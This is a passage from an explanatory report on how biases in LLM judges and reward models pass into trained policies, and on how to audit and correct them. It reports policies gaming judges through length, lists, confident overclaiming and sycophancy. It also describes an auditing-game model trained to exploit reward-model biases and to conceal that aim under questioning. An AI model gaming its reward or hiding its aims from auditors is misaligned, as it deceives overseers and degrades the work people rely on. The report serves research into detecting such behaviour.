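The bonus for brevity removed the reasoning, rather than any bias passed on by the judge. But a developer who watched only the judge's score would have thought the policy was improving. On the judge's open-ended questions, an answer could apparently look helpful without any reasoning behind it. The drop in AIME performance shows how much harm shorter reasoning can do on difficult problems.

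In the run that Raj and colleagues evaluated, the policy improved at several kinds of reasoning, gaining 13.2 points on a programming test and 8.8 on a test of professional and academic knowledge. But when asked to copy a short answer from a passage, it now put the answer in a sentence, which lowered its score by 24 to 38 points. When translating into English, it used the right script only 24.5 per cent of the time, down from 98.6, and often copied the Indian-language source instead.

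The first of these faults seems to be mostly one of presentation. When Raj and colleagues later trained the policy to match an earlier version of itself, using only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, it regained 74 to 99 per cent of what it had lost on the copying tasks. That recovery would be very unlikely if the policy had forgotten how to read the passages. Such lapses also occur without learned judges. The company's released model trained on tasks that programs could check, and the share of Indian-language copying questions that it answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent, because nothing in the reward required the right language.

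### Professions without a trained policy

No experiment has yet tested these findings together in a single profession. Sahoo and Shenk switched off their model's hidden reasoning, and so did *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so their results can't show whether a biased judge would shorten or distort the hidden reasoning of a legal or medical model. Gnani.AI's model did use hidden reasoning, but its evaluation covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and language tasks.

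No one has yet tested how a learned judge affects a policy in law. Huang and colleagues mention two Chinese legal models trained by reinforcement learning, LegalDelta and Unilaw-R1, but both projects relied largely on questions with checkable answers and aimed to improve legal reasoning rather than trace a judge's bias. In science, researchers have trained policies with rubrics and citation-based judges, but no one has yet carried out the proposals from the policies that write research ideas. There appear to be no experiments of this kind in accountancy, engineering, teaching or social work.

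In the medical results, adding material did the most harm where one decision mattered more than everything else in the answer. An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts and an engineer's verdict on a bridge are decisions of this kind, so a policy trained on a long checklist in either field could plausibly bury its conclusion, as the medical policy did.

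## How to find a judge's biases before and during training

In the medical experiment where the advice to call an ambulance ended up deep inside a long answer, most of the decline came within 50 training steps, so it is better to find the judge's faults before training starts. Developers can do some tests at that stage because they need only the judge and a set of answers. Other tests need a policy that has begun to train.

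### Changing one feature at a time

The basic test is a controlled edit, in which an auditor changes one feature of an answer, keeps the content the same and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used automated edits of this kind to measure 12 biases in LLM judges.

Suppose a developer has 200 pairs of legal answers, and the judge has already picked a winner in each. A language model rewrites every losing answer as a list with the same content, and the judge compares the pairs again. This reverses 46 verdicts (23 per cent). Some might have changed anyway, because judges are inconsistent and any rewriting may help a weak answer. So the developer also has the model paraphrase each losing answer in ordinary prose, and 14 verdicts reverse. Six verdicts reverse in both tests, so 40 reverse only with the list and 8 only with the paraphrase.

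effect of the list = (40 − 8) / 200 = 16 percentage points

standard error = √(40 + 8 − (40 − 8)² / 200) / 200 = 3.3 points

95 per cent interval = 16 ± 1.96 × 3.3, or about 10 to 22 points

With 50 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 3 to 29 points, which is too wide to be much use.

The control matters because judges can be very unstable. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested models that judge edited images. One, Qwen3.5, reversed 10.5 per cent of its verdicts when the experimenters repeated the question, and 60.9 per cent when they swapped the order of the two images. An auditor who compares answers in pairs should therefore present each pair in both orders. A reward model that scores each answer separately has no order effect.

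Counting reversals can miss a small bias, since a bonus of 0.02 reverses a verdict only if the two scores were closer than that. If the judge gives numerical scores, the auditor can measure the change in score instead. With 200 edited answers, an average rise of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95 per cent interval is 0.006 to 0.034. A bonus of this size is worth detecting because GRPO can turn it into a strong training signal when answers are nearly tied.

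*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses human preferences to decide which features to edit. The method looks for features that could explain why people and an LLM judge disagreed in some cases, then edits those features into cases where people and the judge agreed and records how often the judge's verdict changes. The original verdict in those cases was probably right, so a reversal is probably a mistake.

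EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study that used 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6 per cent of verdicts on average, and 39.4 per cent of GPT-4o's. The averages for the other four features were 19.6 per cent for a focus on implementation, 15.4 for a professional tone, 8.3 for technical jargon and 7.9 for narrative structure. Since the last two rewrites reversed few verdicts, most of the effect of lists probably comes from the lists rather than from rewriting in general. Some of the effect may still be deserved, because a "comprehensive" list may also cover more than the original answer.

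Soumik's *Judging the Judges* also points to format as the main problem. On a scale where zero means no preference, the five judges' style biases ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. Soumik also included pairs in which one answer was cut short. Every judge picked the complete answer in at least 88 per cent of these, even Claude Sonnet 4, which otherwise leaned towards shorter answers. Without these pairs, an auditor might have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded missing content.

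### Edits that should change the verdict

An audit also needs edits that make an answer worse, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass any test that counts only unwanted reversals. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives instructions for one such edit, which suits research and medicine. A language model rewrites a scientific sentence to claim more than the evidence supports, while keeping every number, name and finding unchanged and the length nearly the same. For example, a treatment that "may reduce" pain in some patients might become one that "reduces" it. If the judge scores the stronger claim as high or higher, a policy can gain by overclaiming.

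Language models usually write the edits, and another model asked to confirm that the meaning survived can miss a change. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) planted a change of meaning in each of 80 passages, mostly by altering a word for possibility, frequency or quantity, and asked four models whether the new version was acceptable. The models wrongly approved 47 of 301 versions (16 per cent) with only the planted change, and 166 of 310 (54 per cent) when another model had also reworded the rest of the passage. Telling them to check specifically for such things as negation, frequency and scope cut the latter rate to 20 of 313 (6 per cent). Without such a checklist, an auditor who relies on a model's approval could easily mistake a change of meaning for a harmless change of format.

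Controlled edits can detect only the biases that somebody thinks to test for. In Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment, swapping names and pronouns did not reveal the bias when it depended on the applicant's major.

### Searching for unsuspected biases

An auditor can test a reward model on every possible one-word answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Christian and colleagues used the same method in their later comparison of Llama's and Gemma's values.

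Sorting the tokens by score revealed biases that a list of suspected ones might have left out. A Llama-based reward model with 3 billion parameters gave "freedom" 3.4 and "homosexuals" −11.3, about as low as the code fragment ".assertFalse". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that annotators reject, so the reward model learns to give any mention of them a lower score. A few replies, including "depends", scored well for both the best and the worst thing ever. In a legal or medical judge, a bias toward answers that fit any question would be a serious fault.

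Other patterns in the scores are less certain. When the question asked for the "best" thing, common words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models, but the effect was statistically significant in only two after adjusting for how positive or negative the words are. When it asked for the "worst" thing, the effect was significant in seven models before the adjustment and eight after.

Scoring every possible answer is practical only for single tokens, because the Llama vocabulary allows 16 billion two-token answers. It requires a numerical score, which a judge that writes out a verdict doesn't provide. Also, a word that scores badly alone may not lower the score of a paragraph. An auditor of a citation-trained judge could adapt the approach by replacing the name of the method in an abstract with each word in turn. The highest-scoring words would show which fashionable terms the judge rewards.

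For longer answers, a language model can search for biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one propose possible biases in plain language and refine them over repeated rounds. The search recovered known biases and also found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. Few auditors would have thought to test for spacing. Refining the candidates in rounds worked better than generating one large batch and keeping the best.

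*RewardExplainer* (2026) used only 50 pairs of answers to generate candidate explanations for a reward model's preferences. It tested them with edited answers and kept six, including padding, uncertainty expressed in numbers, and polished or prestigious language. The last would be an obvious thing to check for in a judge trained on citations.

Automated searches also produce some candidates that auditors can't use. The biases that *BiasScope* (2026) lists for Qwen3-8B include a preference for answers with explanations that add nothing, which an auditor can easily test. But the list also includes a "numerical bias" that is largely a matter of getting sums wrong, which Zhou and colleagues would class as a lack of ability. The entry for confirmation bias is a textbook definition of the human habit, without a specific feature to edit. Every candidate therefore needs a test with controlled edits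 to new answers before anyone acts on it.

Two methods start from the judge's behaviour as a whole. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to distil a reward model into a readable rubric. A strange criterion in the rubric would be a good clue to a bias, though a bias that is hard to put into words may not appear there. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to guide the search for answers it misjudges, without a list of suspected features.

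None of these searches can show that a judge is free of bias, but an auditor can estimate how much a search misses by planting ten biases in a copy of the judge and counting how many the search finds.

### Testing criteria separately and together

Judges that apply a rubric or a set of rules need a further test, because the verdict on one rule can depend on how many others are in the prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply calls it generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't encourage the parent to consult a medical professional. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke the rule on regulated advice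 when the prompt contained only that rule, but found no violations when it contained all 57 rules.

The inconsistency was nearly always towards leniency, and it grew with the number of rules in every model tested. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment and the gold judge in Liu and colleagues', was inconsistent in the same way. In one example, a reply urged a user who felt "a bit buzzed" to drive in place of a drunker friend. The model judged that the reply encouraged illegal behaviour when given only the single rule, but that it was "encouraging safe behavior" when given all 57.

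These results suggest that a developer who puts a 40-item rubric into one prompt to save money, instead of making 40 separate calls, would change the reward. GRPO would cancel the extra leniency if every answer benefited equally, but answers whose faults are easy to overlook probably benefit more. Training the judge further and wording the rules more clearly helped reliably, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not.

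The test reveals a contradiction but can't settle which verdict is right, so someone with the relevant expertise has to look at the case. Some rules may be too vague to interpret consistently. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* compared judge models on 5,000 real conversations, using 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. Comparing judges this way takes little effort and can identify criteria that need rewriting before training starts, although judges that agree may share an error.

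### Why a good benchmark score isn't enough

Most developers choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs. Benchmark builders tend to choose pairs with a clear winner, because people need to agree on the correct label. Suppose the better answer in every pair deserves a score at least 0.5 points higher than the worse one, and an otherwise accurate judge adds 0.2 points for a confident tone. The bonus never changes which answer wins, so the judge scores 100 per cent. In GRPO the same judge has to rank eight answers from one policy. These may differ in quality by only a few hundredths of a point, in which case the bonus makes the confident answers win almost every time.

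A bias may also affect too few pairs to change a judge's benchmark score much. If only 20 of 1,000 pairs differ in whether they cite a fashionable method, getting all 20 wrong lowers the judge's accuracy by only two percentage points, yet a policy trained with that judge can learn to cite the method in every answer.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, an educational technology centre at the National University of Singapore, examines models that check feedback on faulty Python programs. The models accepted over 96 per cent of correct outputs but caught under 25 per cent of wrong ones. A judge with those rates is right about 89 per cent of the time when nine outputs in ten are correct, but only about 60 per cent of the time when half are wrong. A weak policy could easily get half its answers wrong on a hard training set.

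A judge can pass a test with matched pairs and still reward an unwanted feature during training if the policy's better answers tend to have it, as with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. Rubrics are another weak point. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports altered rubrics that left a judge's benchmark accuracy intact while the policy trained on the judge's verdicts got worse. A developer therefore has to examine the policy as well as the judge.

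### Auditing the trained policy

An auditor might begin by asking the policy what it has learned to do. Anthropic's researchers have tested how well this works on a model they trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it does so. Four teams of people investigated the original model in an auditing game, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version built from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages.

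1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a taste for film recommendations, needless decimal places and the populations of countries in brackets.
2. They had it write several answers to each prompt, paired those that exploited the most biases with those that exploited the fewest, and trained it to prefer the former. They used 46 biases for this and held back 5.
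3. They trained it to conceal its aim under questioning.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-back biases more often, although none of the preference pairs contained examples of this. Training the model to imitate the high-scoring answers generalised less well. The model had apparently learned to give its answers whatever features the documents described as raising reward models' scores.

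Before the third stage, an automated interrogator often got the model to admit what it was doing. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the biases or wrote the opening words of the model's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect methods, in which the model wrote the user's side of a conversation or continued a third-person account of an assistant behaving oddly. These had produced relevant information in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original model, respectively, but almost never did so with the replica.

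Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One of the 20 most active features responded both when the model read the invented documents and when it exploited several of the biases, for example by recommending a film or adding a needless decimal. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. It is unclear whether an outsider would have recognised what the feature meant, because the researchers already knew which biases to look for and did not run a new auditing game.

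An auditor could have exposed this model more simply by counting film recommendations before and after training. The count would have risen because the model kept exploiting the biases after it learned to conceal its aim. It is hard to know what to count, but the automated searches can help if the auditor runs them on the policy's early and late answers.

The experiment shows that such a habit can be hard to uncover by questioning, but it gives little evidence of how often judges create one. The replica learned about the biases from documents, and a classifier scored its answers using the researchers' list. An ordinary policy has not been trained to conceal its habits. It has probably not been trained on a description of its judge's biases either, so it may have no information about them to reveal.

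### A worked audit plan

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy to propose research ideas, using a judge trained on citations. An audit would measure the same features in the citation record, the judge's scores and the policy's ideas, which can show where a bias came from.

1. The developer lists about 20 features, some suggested by researchers in the field and some by an automated search of the judge. Each needs a definition that a program or a reader can apply to any abstract.
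2. Several specialists rate a few hundred papers with the authors and citation counts hidden. Among pairs that they rate equal, the developer counts how often the paper with the feature has more citations. Without label bias, the figure would be about 50 per cent.
3. The developer tests the judge with controlled edits for each feature and subtracts the reversals that neutral paraphrases cause.
4. During training, the policy answers the same 300 prompts at several checkpoints, and the developer counts the features in its ideas.
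5. A second policy trains under identical settings with a judge that has never seen the citation labels, as in Tong and colleagues' control run.

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Wins more citations at equal quality (%) | Extra reversals by the judge (points) | Policy at step 0 (%) | Step 100 (%) | Step 400 (%) | Control policy at step 400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
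| Fashionable method | 62 | 14 | 12 | 24 | 55 | 16 |
| Claims without hedges | 50 | 11 | 30 | 41 | 70 | 68 |
| Phrasing typical of large laboratories | 64 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three or more methods combined | 51 | 0 | 20 | 33 | 60 | 31 |

The fashionable method has an advantage in the record, the judge favours it, and it spreads much further in the main policy than in the control. We would expect this pattern if label bias passed through the judge into the policy. Unhedged claims have no advantage in the record and spread just as far under the control judge, so the preference probably comes from the underlying language model, and better citation labels would not remove it. Large-laboratory phrasing has an advantage in the record, but the judge does not seem to have learned it. The phrasing is also rare in the policy's ideas, so the developer should keep counting how often it appears.

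The increase in combined methods is the hardest to interpret, because the edits revealed no bias toward them and yet they became three times as common. Ideas that combine methods may be better, or the policy may combine them in a way that the judge favors but the edits didn't imitate. The developer can repeat the edits on the policy's ideas from step 400 and ask specialists whether the combinations are an improvement, without telling them which policy wrote which idea.

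The developer could stop at step 100 instead of waiting for step 400, because with 300 prompts the rise in fashionable methods from 12 to 24 per cent already has a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 18 points. That interval covers only the sampling of ideas, not the differences between training runs, so the comparison with the control needs several runs of each. If the developer tests 20 features at a 5 per cent threshold, about one will be a false positive, so any finding should be confirmed on held-out prompts.

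At each checkpoint, a reference judge from a model family unrelated to either the policy or the training judge can score the new ideas. If the training judge uses a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, or their self-internalisation gap, which takes less computation, can also serve as a warning sign. Specialists should still read a sample, and if they come from different schools of thought, the developer should report each group's verdicts separately. In *Jury Duty* (Joty, 2026), American and Chinese annotators evaluated images of food, fashion and architecture. Each group agreed well internally, but the two groups' evaluations had a correlation of −0.12, so an average would have described neither group.

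Before training, the developer should decide what result will stop the run, such as a rise of ten points in a feature that specialists don't consider an improvement. After changing the judge, the developer has to repeat the audit on ideas from a newly trained policy, since a fixed audit set provably can't certify that a correction has worked.

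## Whether a bias can be removed without another taking its place

When an audit finds that a judge favours long or confident answers, the developer can retrain the judge, change the text it reads or adjust the scores it gives. These corrections usually reduce the bias they target. But training still moves the policy towards whatever answers score highest after the correction, and those answers may score well because of a bias nobody has corrected. Researchers often check whether the targeted bias has shrunk, but rarely whether the policy trained afterwards has picked up another one.

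### Retraining the judge on misleading examples

A judge can unlearn a bias by training on pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge favours. Zhou and colleagues built such pairs for 12 biases, including length, formatting, a confident tone and appeals to authority. They had GPT-4o add worse answers to ordinary preference pairs. These answers contained subtle errors but prominently displayed one of the features. GPT-4o then checked that the original better answer was still the best, and the 11.9 per cent of examples that failed were removed. For biases triggered by the judge's prompt, such as by a note that most people prefer one answer, they changed the prompt and left the answers unchanged.

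For reward models, the training loss compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + sum of exp(s⁻/τ) over the worse answers)]

Here s⁺ is the better answer's score, s⁻ is a worse answer's score, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The loss is small only when the better answer clearly outscores every worse one, including the attractive ones. Judges that write out a verdict were instead trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

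Zhou and colleagues measured bias sensitivity, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the biasing feature is added to a pair. The table compares judges trained on ordinary pairs with judges also trained on the misleading ones.

| Judge | Training pairs | Bias sensitivity (%) | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on altered pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, written verdicts | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
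| Qwen, written verdicts | With misleading | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Qwen reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen reward model | With misleading | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| Llama reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama reward model | With misleading | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 |

These are large reductions. The lowest sensitivity among 18 existing judges was 10.2 per cent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the retrained judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the reduction came from the new data, since the Qwen reward model's sensitivity fell to 14.4 per cent even with an older loss function. Results on general tests of judging were mixed but mostly close to those of the ordinary judges. The largest loss was four points, for the Llama reward model on JudgeBench.

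The last column, however, suggests that the judges learned to count the added features against an answer. A judge that ignored these features would do about equally well on original and altered pairs. After the new training, all three judges did 5 to 6.5 points better on the altered pairs, where the worse answer is usually the one with the added feature. Part of the gap may come from how Zhou and colleagues selected the test pairs, since they kept only altered pairs that a strong model still ranked correctly. If the judges have overcorrected, a policy trained with one of them could learn to avoid citations or headings even where these help the reader. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy, and their test covered the same 12 biases as the training data.

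One way to avoid overcorrection, which Zhou and colleagues mention in recent work on training judges by reinforcement learning, is to make the feature useless for earning reward. If the confident answer is the better one in exactly half of the training pairs, a judge that always picks it earns an average reward of 0.5, and so does a judge that always rejects it. Guessing earns the same, so the reward favours neither habit. If the confident answer is the worse one in 80 per cent of pairs, always rejecting it earns an average of 0.8, and the judge will learn to do that.

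The legal reward models that Franzone and colleagues trained had this kind of length imbalance because refusals, the better replies when evidence was missing, tended to be short. Balancing the lengths produced most of the judge's gain in accuracy. The best version, which also trained on general examples of staying faithful to supplied text, was up to 25.6 percentage points more accurate than the untrained judge. Accuracy on questions about American housing law rose by 16.2 points, although the legal training pairs were mainly about Australian criminal law, so the judge had probably learned more than a rule about length.

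Franzone and colleagues also switched the score in their legal test from the total log-probability to the average per token. A refusal of 10 tokens averaging −1 has a total of −10, and an answer of 100 tokens averaging −0.5 has a total of −50, so the refusal scores higher by total but lower by average. Averaging removes the automatic penalty for length, but it may add a preference for long replies, because later words are often easier to predict from the earlier ones.

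### Rewording answers before the judge reads them

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and remove the feature it is biased toward from the text it scores. In TIGER, Gu and colleagues' system for generating research ideas, a language model rewrites each idea to remove promotional wording and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. A judge trained on a researcher's ratings then gives the rewritten version a taste score. GRPO uses that score, minus several penalties, as the reward for the original text.

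A separate judge grades the idea from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, such as novelty and feasibility, and each grade s deducts (4 − s)/4 points from the taste score. The length penalty is zero up to 2,000 characters and then rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000. For example, an idea with a taste score of 4.6, grades of 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and a length of 2,500 characters would receive 4.6 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 3.1 points.

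To measure the effect of rewriting, Gu and colleagues trained another policy without it, using a judge fitted to GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings. Terra preferred the ideas of the policy trained with rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons. If Terra had no preference, a result at least this high would occur about one time in fifteen, so the evidence is weak. A win rate also doesn't show whether the policy's own wording became plainer. Because the rewriting model cleans up every idea before scoring, the taste judge no longer rewards promotional language but doesn't penalise it either.

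Even with rewriting, bias can affect the reward in other ways. The judge that grades quality reads the original idea, so any bias it has toward polished prose still affects the reward. A faithful rewrite will also keep a fashionable method, because the method is part of the idea's content. Gu and colleagues also say that further work should check whether rewriting preserves the content.

### Subtracting a bias from the score

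Many corrections work directly on the number. The developer estimates how much the score rises with a feature and subtracts that amount:

corrected score = score − g × feature

where g is the slope fitted on a fixed set of answers. If a reward model adds half a point per 100 tokens, a 300-token answer with a score of 7.0 drops to 5.5 and a 100-token answer with a score of 6.2 drops to 5.7, so the shorter one now wins. Fein and colleagues make this kind of correction with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a feature from the reward model's internal activity. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by a team that includes Fein, reports a re-test of the method on five reward models with best-of-N sampling. The quality of the selected answers improved with four of them and fell in at least one setting with the fifth.

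The same team also tested *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the answers to all the questions were pooled. But GRPO and best-of-N compare answers to the same question. Within questions, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the relation with length was stronger than before the correction. The pooled figure didn't show this because it also reflects differences between questions. For example, some questions call for long answers, which may score highly whatever the policy writes. On school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, the four newer ones more strongly than before. With one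 reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for sycophancy from a precise goal, which is to stop agreement with users' false beliefs from becoming more common while changing the result of training as little as possible. They consider all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy does, and among these they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that uncorrected training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one. A developer can reach it by subtracting an amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief:

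λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

As before, M₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Subtracting λ from the reward of agreeing answers multiplies M₁ by exp(−λ/β), and agreement stays at its starting rate when this product equals M₀.

The penalty λ needed to keep agreement from rising depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier hypothetical case, every correcting answer scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 3. With β = 1, agreement falls without a penalty, so λ is zero. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.25, training without a penalty would raise agreement from 20 to 88 per cent, and a λ of 0.85 keeps it at 20.

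The penalty controls how often the policy agrees with a false belief, but not which agreeing answers it favours. Every agreeing answer loses the same 0.85 points, so their relative ranking is unchanged, and in this example more than 99.9 per cent of the agreeing answers that remain are the ones that scored 3. If those answers scored well because they flattered the user, the policy would agree no more often than before, but almost all of its agreeing answers would be flattering.

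Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They report that a penalty of this type reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling in earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024). The penalty requires a detector of agreement, and the policy may exploit the detector's mistakes. For instance, a response can endorse a belief through selective framing without stating it, and the detector may miss this.

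### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

The clearest evidence that a correction can shift a bias comes from a GRPO experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a penalty on length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty (λ = 0) with those trained with the strongest one (λ = 8).

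| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. It also made the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate, and the policy's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would have missed this because scores there did not change. With training but no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the damage rather than reinforcement learning itself.

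The researchers argue that the policy shifted from one bias to another. Hedges add length, and reward models tend to score confident statements higher, so leaving out a hedge both reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. This fits the rise in confidence but explains the loss of accuracy less well, since accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only four. Perhaps shorter answers also left out useful reasoning. A run with the same penalty and a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate the two explanations.

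The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the same reward model scored better answers about 9 points above worse ones on average. The prompts were different, but the comparison suggests that cutting 100 tokens could raise the score nearly as much as giving a better answer. A smaller penalty might have done less harm.

### How a penalty on length can raise confidence

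A small example shows how this can happen even when the correction leaves the judge's taste for confidence untouched. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

score = 0.2 × length + 0.1 × confidence + 0.2 × accuracy

with each quantity measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. In the starting policy's answers, length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence, because longer answers contain more hedges, and +0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

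If these quantities are normally distributed, the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form. The average of each quantity moves from zero to

(its own weight + the sum of each other weight × its correlation with that quantity) / β

With β = 0.2, average confidence under the original score is (0.1 − 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.2, or 0.1. When the developer removes the length term from the score, average confidence rises to 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5. The other averages are calculated the same way.

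| Average | Starting policy | Trained on original score | Trained without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The weight on confidence stayed at 0.1. Under the original score, the reward for length kept confidence down because long answers tended to hedge. Once that reward was removed, the judge's existing preference for confidence took effect. Accuracy fell because the reward for length had also favoured accurate answers.

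In general, when length has a weight of a and a correlation of ρ with confidence, removing the length term changes average confidence by −ρa/β. If longer answers had been more confident, with a correlation of +0.4, the correction would have lowered average confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, reducing both biases. The effect of the correction on confidence therefore depends as much on the starting policy's answers as on the judge.

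Correlations of this kind exist in real models. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment, although this correlation suggests that a length penalty could also increase it. Such a correlation is therefore a reason to measure a feature during training, but it does not reliably predict how the feature will change.

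### The possible outcomes of a correction

The paper compares a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. It classifies each correction by whether true quality rises or falls and whether any unwanted feature other than the target changes.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
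| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Small differences always appear by chance in real experiments, so the researchers count a change only if it is larger than the sampling error. They place the length-penalty experiment in the bottom right cell.

The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. The slope g may differ between topics, or between answers rated by people and answers rated by a language model. In the paper's simulations, changing the average of the audit set was enough to turn a harmful substitution into a contaminated success.

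Overcorrection has two causes that call for different remedies. The correction may be too large, in which case subtracting half as much could work. Or the feature may carry useful information, as length does when a longer answer explains more, so removing any of it makes the score less accurate. A developer can find out which applies by training with several partial corrections. In the example above, accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the length term removed, so no partial correction would do better than leaving the term in place.

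Under this classification, a change in another unwanted feature counts as substitution whether that feature increases or decreases, so even a correction that also reduced a second bias would appear in the right-hand column. The direction and size of each change are more useful than the label to a developer choosing between judges.

### Why a fixed audit set cannot distinguish the outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected judge on a fixed audit set. They may check that its scores no longer rise with answer length and that it still picks the better answer. Researchers have proved that no test of this kind can identify the outcome of training a model with that judge, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the audit set.

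The proof uses four starting policies with the same judge, correction and audit set, so any number calculated from those three is the same in all four cases. The policies differ only in how length is related to the other quantities in the answers they write. The table gives the effect of removing the length term when every weight is 1 and β is 1. The paper's proof allows any small positive number where the table has +0.1.

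| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The same judge can be safe for one policy and harmful for another, depending on what each policy writes. A more detailed benchmark would not help, because it would still lack that information.

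Benchmarks that use only rankings also can't detect changes in the overall size of the scores, which a correction often causes. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β, so optimisation becomes stronger. GRPO largely avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores.

The researchers acknowledge that the result applies only when the audit answers differ from those of the starting policy. A developer who samples the audit set from the starting policy and knows β can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each answer by exp(score/β). The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting policy hardly ever produces. It is unavailable when the developer trains without a KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues did, because then there is no β.

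### Testing the policy that the corrected judge trains

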